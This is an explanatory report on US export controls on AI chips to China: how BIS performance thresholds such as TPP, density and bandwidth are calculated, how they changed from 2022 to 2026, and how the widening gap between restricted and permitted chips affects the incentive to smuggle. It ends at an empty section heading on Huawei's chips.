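# How Performance Thresholds in Chip Export Controls Affect the Incentive to Smuggle

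## What the chip controls restrict and what counts as smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It sorts chips mainly by how fast they compute. A chip above a set level, the performance threshold, needs a licence, and a chip below it generally does not. Smugglers have still brought chips above the threshold into China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, conceded after questioning in Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up there, as Gioino reported in *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026). The level of the threshold matters to smugglers because it determines how far a smuggled chip outperforms the best chip a Chinese buyer can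 legally import.

### AI chips, servers and a common unit

An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations of AI, which multiply and add big grids of numbers. It carries out thousands of simple operations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions. AI chips developed from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Only a few companies can manufacture AI chips, and the specialised memory the chips need is also scarce. A buyer whom Nvidia must refuse therefore has few other suppliers, which gives the controls much of their force.

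Companies that train large models buy servers more often than loose chips. A server is a rack-mounted computer, and an AI server commonly holds eight AI chips together with memory, storage and networking equipment. A data centre links many servers and supplies them with power and cooling. The links matter because a large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found this arrangement in the training code that the Chinese technology company Tencent published with its model Hunyuan-Large. The code called for eight GPUs in each server and fast direct connections between servers. BIS therefore controls both restricted chips and the computers that contain them, and smugglers may ship complete servers.

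Since buyers own chips of several generations, a bare count of chips is a poor guide to computing capacity. Analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, normally measured at 8-bit precision (each number takes up eight binary digits):

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion such operations a second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, peaks at about 296 trillion, so a thousand H20s come to roughly 150 H100-equivalents. This conversion ignores memory. Gupta and colleagues point out that the H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's usual 80. On tasks limited by memory, an H20 is therefore worth more than 15 per cent of an H100.

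### What BIS set out to prevent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons when it began controlling AI chips by performance. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said that China's armed forces use advanced computing to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. Much of this work involves simulation or the analysis of large volumes of data, and more computing capacity lets engineers run more simulations or more detailed ones.

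The controls also had a broader aim than the military one. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), links them to a declaration by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, that the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, takes thousands of advanced chips, so a country short of chips trains fewer or smaller models. By November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was treating the models themselves as the danger. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyber-espionage, weaponised disinformation and weapons development among the things advanced models could support.

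Smuggling threatens some of these aims more than others. A weapons laboratory that could do its work with a few hundred chips might get them through small-scale smuggling, even if the controls keep the country's total supply low. A company training frontier models needs thousands of chips every year, and a smuggling network of that size is harder to hide.

Unlike a ban on sales to the Chinese military, a performance threshold doesn't require exporters to judge which chips will serve a forbidden use, but it also covers harmless buyers. BIS wrote in the 2022 rule that this judgement is harder because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of deliberately joining civilian and military research. The agency also restricts sales by buyer. It already kept an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence, and 28 of the Chinese organisations on it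 came under wider restrictions in October 2022.

### How a licence requirement works

An exporter can lawfully ship a chip that requires a licence if BIS approves a licence application before shipment. BIS and other government agencies review the application, and the likely outcome depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and weigh the particular chip, buyer and use.

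From 2022, most applications to send AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one band of chips, which includes Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave. The bureau still expected about a hundred more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when there is no presumption of denial. H200s sent to China from a third country still face that presumption.

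A permitted chip is one that can legally be sold to the destination, either because it falls below the threshold or because BIS has licensed the sale. Whether a chip is permitted therefore depends on more than its hardware. An H200 is permitted if it enters China under a licence and restricted if it enters without one.

The licence requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, as well as exports from the United States. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply restricted chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the firm itself is elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

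### Four sources of computing capacity

A Chinese user who wants computing capacity can import permitted chips, buy chips made in China, rent capacity abroad over a network, or buy smuggled chips.

**Permitted chips** can later become restricted. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China until the US government restricted it in April 2025. Chinese companies have stockpiled chips ahead of expected restrictions, and chips lawfully imported before a rule took effect remain in use, which makes evidence from inside Chinese data centres harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues cite Tencent's statement that it ran experiments for a 2024 image model on Nvidia A100s, but this is weak evidence of smuggling because Nvidia sold A100s freely in China before October 2022. H100s are harder to explain by stockpiling because they reached the market only as the controls began, though a research team could have rented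 them.

**Domestic chips**, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, do not need a US export licence simply to be sold by a Chinese supplier to a Chinese customer. US rules still affect how they are made, because BIS claims authority over some foreign products that depend on American technology. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was under investigation for its part in making chips for Huawei. It also found that domestic chips were a poor substitute at the time. Of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 with known training hardware, developers had trained only two on Chinese chips.

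**Remote access** means using chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. For years the controls did not cover it. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not import. The *Financial Times* found that two companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, were using A100s through a cloud provider, according to Gupta and colleagues.

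The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that BIS narrowed this route in November 2026 to align the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the rules' main measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals some 760 H100s. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, and it also covers operators that take on Chinese customers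 after the chips have arrived. BIS reviews applications case by case, exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Remote access remains lawful in small volumes, for exempt uses and under licence. The status of older arrangements is less clear because Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about them contestable.

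**Smuggled chips** are the only source that always breaks US rules. Smuggling here means physically moving restricted chips into China in breach of US export rules. Diversion is broader and means sending a lawfully bought chip to a destination or user that the rules forbid. If a cloud company in Malaysia lawfully buys servers and then ships them to Shenzhen without a licence, that is both diversion and smuggling. If it instead hands them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, that is diversion but not smuggling, because the servers have not been moved into China. Neither term covers a chip that a designer has deliberately built to fall just below the threshold, which CSIS classes as legal circumvention, not illegal evasion.

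The legal risk of smuggling is greater outside China than inside it. Selling a restricted chip inside China is generally not a crime under Chinese law, even though the American rules also claim to govern transfers within the country. Sellers there advertise openly, and CNAS researchers who searched three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Many listings had photographs, but the researchers considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable. American prosecutors can more easily reach the people who buy the chips elsewhere and ship them, so most deterrence has to happen before the chips enter China.

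### What a stricter threshold might do

A stricter threshold removes some permitted chips from the Chinese market, which can both reduce the computing capacity China obtains and shift part of the demand to smugglers. Suppose a lower threshold cuts legal imports by 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and smugglers respond by bringing in an extra 30,000. China still gets 70,000 fewer a year than before, unless domestic production or remote access makes up the difference. A rise in smuggling is therefore not enough to conclude that a threshold has failed. That depends on how much of the lost capacity smuggling, domestic production and remote access replace, and how much enforcement can reduce that share.

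Some want to keep thresholds tight and enforce them more strictly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale" to China. CNAS proposed ways to strengthen enforcement, including a larger budget for BIS and software that could let a chip's owner prove the chip is outside China.

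Others would raise the threshold or license stronger chips, arguing that a buyer who can get a good chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the H200 decision on different grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Sceptics doubt that hardware controls work at any level, because Chinese companies obtain restricted chips anyway and better software gets more performance out of the permitted ones. Gupta and colleagues base much of this argument on Hunyuan-Large, a model Tencent trained on H20s while Nvidia could still sell them to China. It matched leading open models of 2024 on several standard tests.

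## How the thresholds are calculated and how they have changed

BIS set its first performance threshold for AI chips in October 2022 and has changed or added to it four times since. The central figure from that first rule, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, still applies. BIS has mainly changed the tests applied alongside it. One of these changes cut the speed of the best chip China could legally buy from the full computing speed of an H100 to about 15 per cent of it.

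### Total processing performance

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI chips do this in blocks. The matrix circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulate operations, in one tick of the chip's clock, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* TPP measures how many of these operations a chip can perform each second, weighted by the length of the numbers:

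TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count them this way, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

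Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. According to CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, BIS also uses the chip's speed on dense matrices. It therefore doesn't count the higher speed, usually double, that Nvidia advertises for its recent chips on sparse matrices, which contain many zeros. These chips can skip the zeros if they make up at least two of every four neighbouring values.

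For the H100, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without it, the figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion.
2. Since each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, the chip performs 989.5 trillion of them a second.
3. TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.
4. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so the result is again 15,832.

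The same method gives these values for the H20 and for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. Speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Highest product | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | not supported | 296 × 8 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 1,979 | not supported | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | about 14,000 | 14,000 × 4 | about 56,000 |

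Multiplying speed by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it works with shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular measure of Nvidia's progress for mixing 16-bit and 4-bit speeds, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. TPP mostly avoids this problem, but the B300 is an exception because its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, so the 4-bit figure sets its TPP. A developer who trains at 8 bits gets performance closer to a TPP of 36,000.

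BIS applies the formula to the finished product. The H20 and the H100 use the same design of die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, but Nvidia disables much of it in the H20, so the H20 scores lower. Designers can't escape the threshold by splitting a powerful chip into weaker pieces, because BIS adds up the performance of everything on a circuit board. The formula doesn't account for how well software uses the chip, or how fast the chip reads its memory and communicates with other chips. BIS has used separate tests for memory and communication.

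### October 2022: computing speed and links between chips

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that both had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions. BIS defined computing speed slightly differently at the time, but CSET considers that measure extremely similar to TPP.

Nvidia's leading chip of the previous generation, the A100, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link bandwidth of 600 GB/s. The bandwidth condition had a technical rationale, since chips that train a large model together must wait for data from one another when the links between them are slow.

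The 2022 control covered only chips that reached both the computing and link-speed thresholds, so a designer could avoid the licence requirement by getting below either one. Slowing the links is much easier than giving up computing speed. Nvidia made the H800 for China with the same computing speed as the H100 and links of 400 GB/s. Chinese companies could therefore still legally buy a chip with more than three times the threshold TPP.

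### October 2023: density replaces link speed

A year later, BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the bandwidth condition. Any chip designed or marketed for data centres now required a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more. The H800 therefore became restricted, although the TPP level had not changed.

BIS also had to consider buyers who would make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSET thinks officials wanted to reach down to a TPP of 1,600 for this reason, but a plain threshold at that level would have covered old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming hardware. BIS instead added a second measure that separates modern chips from old ones:

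Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Better manufacturing fits more circuits into each square millimetre, so a high density indicates an advanced chip. Such chips also tend to use less electricity for the same work, which makes them cheaper to run in large numbers. The area used to calculate density includes every die that does computation and uses the three-dimensional transistors found in processes of about 16 nanometres and below, but not separate stacks of memory. The H100 and H20 both have a die area of 814 square millimetres, which gives the H100 a density of about 19.4 and the H20 about 2.9.

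For data-centre chips, BIS combined the two measures into two tiers of control:

- **Ordinary licence:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Expedited procedure:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Under the expedited procedure, an exporter to China had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipment and wait for a decision. Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips, never needed an ordinary licence, but those with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell under the expedited procedure. CSET gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as an example.

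Together, the two tiers made the practical limit on TPP much lower than 4,800. To avoid both, a chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a density below 1.6, which required at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and up to 3,000 near the top of the range. That is about two to four times the area of the H100's die. Below 2,400, the density only had to stay under 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, so it needed at least 740 square millimetres. Its die is larger than that, so it fell outside both tiers and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

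A designer can lower a chip's performance density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon. But the extra silicon costs money, and a buyer who needs many weak chips must also pay for more servers, networking and power. The rule therefore limited the speed of each chip and made legal computing capacity more expensive.

At the same time, BIS began requiring licences for exports to 43 more countries and for sales almost anywhere to companies headquartered in China. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

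Factories that make chips for other companies had trouble applying the new measures. CSET found that they had no technology for working out TPP or density from a customer's design file, so they relied on what the customer told them. BIS gave them a cruder warning sign to look for. They had to investigate any product that had both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use.

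BIS later told factories to presume that certain advanced chips exceed the threshold unless they have an accepted reason not to. In November 2026 it removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains. These rules affect chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, which would otherwise be an alternative to smuggled ones.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth and the H20

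The H20 had a much lower TPP than the H100 but faster memory, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory for each new word fragment, which takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them. An H20 can read through a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can produce text faster for a single user. When a server handles many users at once, it reuses each value it reads, so the H100's computing speed matters more.

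In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The company said the government was worried about Chinese supercomputers.

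The exact levels became known through another manufacturer. Intel told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, the *Financial Times* reported:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more.

The H20 far exceeded the memory and combined thresholds, although its chip-to-chip links, at 900 GB/s, were below the input/output threshold. Because meeting any one condition was enough to restrict a chip, a designer could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links and leaving the memory fast, as the 2022 wording would have allowed.

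For about four months, Chinese buyers had no legal source of new H20s. In August 2025 the administration agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The same hardware could then be sold legally again under a licence, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it.

### January 2026: stronger chips under licence

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 without raising the level at which a chip needs a licence. It created a band of chips above that level for which officials would consider applications case by case.

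A chip falls within the band if its TPP is under 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is a chip's main working memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule, a chip that reaches either limit is ineligible for the easier review. The 2022 rule, by contrast, controlled a chip only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the controls by getting below one of them.

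The thresholds closely match existing chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's chip is just inside the band, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 is well outside it, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change reduced the performance gap between the best restricted and best permitted chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

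The rule caps exports of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers since its American sales began. A designer that has shipped 1,000,000 units of a chip to American customers can therefore export at most 500,000 to China. The allowance grows as American sales accumulate, which favours established chips over new ones. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, and in any case BIS intended the policy for chips already on the American market when it published the rule.

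BIS describes the cap inconsistently. Its introduction to the rule refers to the amount of product shipped, but the binding text uses total TPP. The two methods could give different results if an exporter sells faster and slower versions as the same product.

The exporter must also show that making the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. It must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security and list any Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely. A cloud company that receives the chips must agree not to pass on the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it.

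The testing laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It can test a sample that it selects from each batch, and it must not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. The tests show whether the hardware matches the application, but not where the chips go after delivery. For that, BIS depends largely on information that the buyer provides through the exporter.

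The administration gave mostly economic reasons for the change. Trump said it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, added that export controls should change as technology changes.

### The 25 per cent charge

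Taxpayers were to benefit from a 25 per cent fee in Trump's December announcement, the law firm Pillsbury reports. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration used an import duty instead. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

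The testing condition links the duty to sales in China. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for Chinese buyers must first go to the United States for testing. Covington, also a law firm, says the duty would presumably be due at that point. The technical limits in the proclamation are similar but not identical to those in the BIS rule, so an exporter has to check a chip against both.

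On a chip with an import value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Someone who smuggles an H200 into China from a third country avoids the duty, the testing and the cap on volume. A legally available chip can therefore still be worth smuggling if the duty, paperwork and delay cost a buyer more than the smuggler's mark-up.

### November 2026: a limit on whole data centres

Every earlier threshold concerned the individual chip. The remote-access limit of 12,000,000 TPP, which took effect on 19 November 2026, instead concerns the total computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese-headquartered companies. It translates into chips as follows:

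- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 = about 214 B300s.
- A server with eight B300s has a TPP of 448,000, so 26 such servers stay within the limit and the 27th exceeds it.

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives rounder figures of 750 H100s or 330 B200s and counts every accelerator in the facility towards the total. But the law firms that analysed the rule tie the limit to the computing supplied to the Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating that capacity from the rest. On their reading, a large data centre could serve a small Chinese customer without this limit triggering a licence requirement.

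The B300's 4-bit speed affects this calculation too. At 8 bits, 214 B300s provide about 490 H100-equivalents, well below the 758 an operator could supply with H100s. The limit is therefore tighter for a Chinese customer who rents the newest chips but does not use 4-bit arithmetic.

Because TPP measures speed, the limit does not restrict how long a customer may run the chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. A customer with 758 H100s could reach that total in about five months. Frontier developers now use far more computing than that, so the limit hinders training the largest models more than smaller projects.

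BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Sites that do not work together each have their own limit. Without this rule, an operator could divide a large cluster among several buildings and stay under the limit in each. Deciding which sites are linked requires information about how an operator runs its network, which is harder to check than a chip's specifications.

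The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. The exemption for recommendation systems is narrow because, according to TechPowerUp, it excludes anything that generates text, images, video or code.

The same rule added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The performance levels for physical exports to China did not change, and the H200 remained the strongest Nvidia chip eligible for case-by-case review.

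### The thresholds compared

The TPP of each chip is in brackets. "Best permitted" refers to chips that a buyer could import into China.

| Rule | What BIS measured | Level | Best permitted Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and link speed; licence needed if a chip reached both levels | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | H800 (15,832) |
| October 2023 | TPP alone, or a lower TPP combined with density | Ordinary licence: 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92. Expedited procedure: from 2,400 with density of 1.6, or from 1,600 with density of 3.2 | H20 (2,368) |
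| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, input/output bandwidth or their total; any one was enough | Reported as 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 GB/s | H20 (2,368), only under licence, which became available in August 2025 |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth; case-by-case review if a chip is below both levels | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200 (15,832), only under licence |
| November 2026 | Total TPP supplied remotely to Chinese-headquartered companies by a data centre or linked group | More than 12,000,000 | H200 (15,832), only under licence; the new limit applies to remote access |

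## How large the performance gap is and why it grows

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that allowing the H200 cut the performance gap from 23.6 to 3.54. They used a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025, taking each chip's peak speeds from Nvidia's own documents where possible and from hardware databases otherwise. They applied the export rules to these chips and compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that each rule allowed.

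The strongest chip in the dataset is the B300, with a TPP of about 56,000. The gaps follow by division:

- Under the 2022 rule, the best permitted chip was the H800: 56,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.54.
- Under the levels BIS set in 2023, it was the H20: 56,000 ÷ 2,368 = 23.6.
- With the H200 allowed: 56,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.54.

All these figures are based on peak speeds, which a chip reaches only at a clock rate it cannot hold for long. They hold only if the controls work and no company outside their scope sells a comparable chip.

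### The gap per dollar

Weaker chips usually cost less, so a buyer can make up part of the gap by buying more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. Those ratios imply that a B300 costs about 4.6 times as much as an H20 and 1.4 times as much as an H200. The prices are less reliable than the speeds because Nvidia does not usually publish retail prices for its top chips, large customers negotiate their own, and the researchers had to exclude about a third of the chips from this part of the analysis.

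Using H20s instead of B300s also raises electricity costs. Matching the peak computing performance of one B300 takes about 24 H20s. A B300 draws up to 1,100 watts and an H20 about 400, so the H20s need more than eight times as much power.

When the performance gap per chip is smaller, matching the better chip's performance can add little to the total cost. Nvidia designed the B30A, a Blackwell-generation chip, for China, but President Trump declined to allow it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak computing and memory bandwidth.

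### The gap at each rule change

The 3.54 figure for the 2022 rule is the gap that rule would have produced in 2025 if BIS had not changed it. Buyers in 2023 faced a different gap because the B300 did not yet exist. The table compares the best Nvidia chip made at each date with the best one China could import.

| Date | Best chip made (TPP) | Best permitted chip (TPP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | H100 (15,832) | A800 (4,992) | 3.2 |
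| Spring 2023 | H100 (15,832) | H800 (15,832) | 1.0 |
| After October 2023 | H100 (15,832) | H20 (2,368) | 6.7 |
| Late 2024 | B200 (about 36,000) | H20 (2,368) | 15.2 |
| April 2025 | B200 (about 36,000) | Chips weaker than the H20 | More than 15.2 |
| Late 2025 | B300 (about 56,000) | H20 (2,368), under licence | 23.6 |
| January 2026 | B300 (about 56,000) | H200 (15,832), under licence | 3.5 |

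The A800 was an A100 with slower links, and for some months it was the best chip Nvidia could offer in China. The H800 then eliminated the gap in TPP. It was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

The 2023 rule opened a 6.7-fold gap. Nvidia's progress then widened it by a factor of 3.5, to 23.6-fold, while the TPP thresholds stayed the same. Part of that progress is useful only to some buyers, because the B300's TPP reflects its unusually high 4-bit speed. For a developer who works at 8 bits, the gap was about 15-fold in late 2025 and about 2.3-fold after January 2026. The gap is also smaller when other designers' chips are counted, since the B300 has only 2.7 times the TPP of AMD's MI325X, which also qualifies for case-by-case review.

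### Why a fixed threshold tightens by itself

Any limit that BIS writes as a fixed number falls further behind the best chip each year. If the best chip's performance grows by a fraction *g* every year, and the best permitted chip stays the same, then after *t* years:

gap = starting gap × (1 + g)^t

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the best Nvidia chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. The 16-bit speed of these chips grew by 68.7 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 months. If an export limit is set at the speed of the best chip, the ratio between the two starts at 1. At this growth rate, the best chip is 1.687² = 2.8 times as fast as the limit after two years and 1.687³ = 4.8 times as fast after three.

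The long-run trend in 16-bit speed includes gains that Nvidia cannot repeat, since adding hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and matrix circuits in 2017 raised that speed roughly tenfold. 16-bit speed has grown more slowly recently. TPP can grow at a different rate from 16-bit speed. Between the H100 in 2022 and the B300 in 2025, TPP rose by about 52 per cent a year and 16-bit speed by about 32 per cent. Memory bandwidth, which BIS now also limits, has grown more slowly than computing speed over the long run.

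| Measure and yearly growth | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, best chips 2007–2025: 68.7% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| TPP, H100 to B300: 52% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, best chips 2007–2025: 29.6% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

At these rates, the January 2026 decision would quickly lose its effect on the gap. The gap between the H200 and the best chip would grow from 3.54 to about 8 in two years at the recent rate of TPP growth, or to about 10 at the long-run 16-bit rate.

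The performance gap changes in jumps, as each generation of chips arrives. Nvidia scheduled its next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. If Huawei's best is still the Ascend 950, which performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, Nvidia's would perform about 35,000 trillion. Its TPP would be about 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's.

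### Where TPP misstates the gap

TPP leaves out memory and link speeds, so how well it describes the gap depends on what the buyer will use the chips for. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations published after the H200 decision, McGuire explains that training a model requires both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while for inference (running a trained model), bandwidth often matters more.

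The H20's faster memory makes it better than the H100 at some inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that, when a server handles few requests at once, the H20's peak text output is 20 per cent higher than the H100's and the wait between word fragments is 25 per cent shorter. A buyer with such work would have gained little by smuggling in an H100 in 2024. Even the B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, though it has 23.6 times the TPP.

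The H20 lacks that advantage during prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt before writing a response. Prefill needs much more arithmetic for each piece of data the chip reads than writing the response does, so the H20's low computing speed limits its performance.

IFP argued in April 2025 that inference had become part of developing frontier models as well as running them. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that worked. Both involve generating large amounts of text. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 195,000 H100s in computing speed, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. The buyers may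 partly have been stockpiling, but an order of that size is hard to explain if the H20 was as weak as its TPP suggests.

TPP understates the performance gap between the H800 and the H100 because it doesn't count the speed of the links between chips, and the H800's links were less than half as fast. DeepSeek lost less performance to the slow links by changing how its H800s divided the work and when they exchanged data. How much the slower links mattered depended on how well a developer's engineers could work around them.

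Scientific simulation, one of the military uses that BIS cited in 2022, often needs 64-bit arithmetic. The H20 is 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 at this arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware, far more than the 6.7-fold gap in TPP. But Nvidia has since reduced 64-bit speed to make room for AI circuits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of its top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022. The H200 uses the same generation of circuits as the H100, so a licensed H200 is at least as fast as Nvidia's newer chips for 64-bit simulation.

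### Huawei's chips as an alternative

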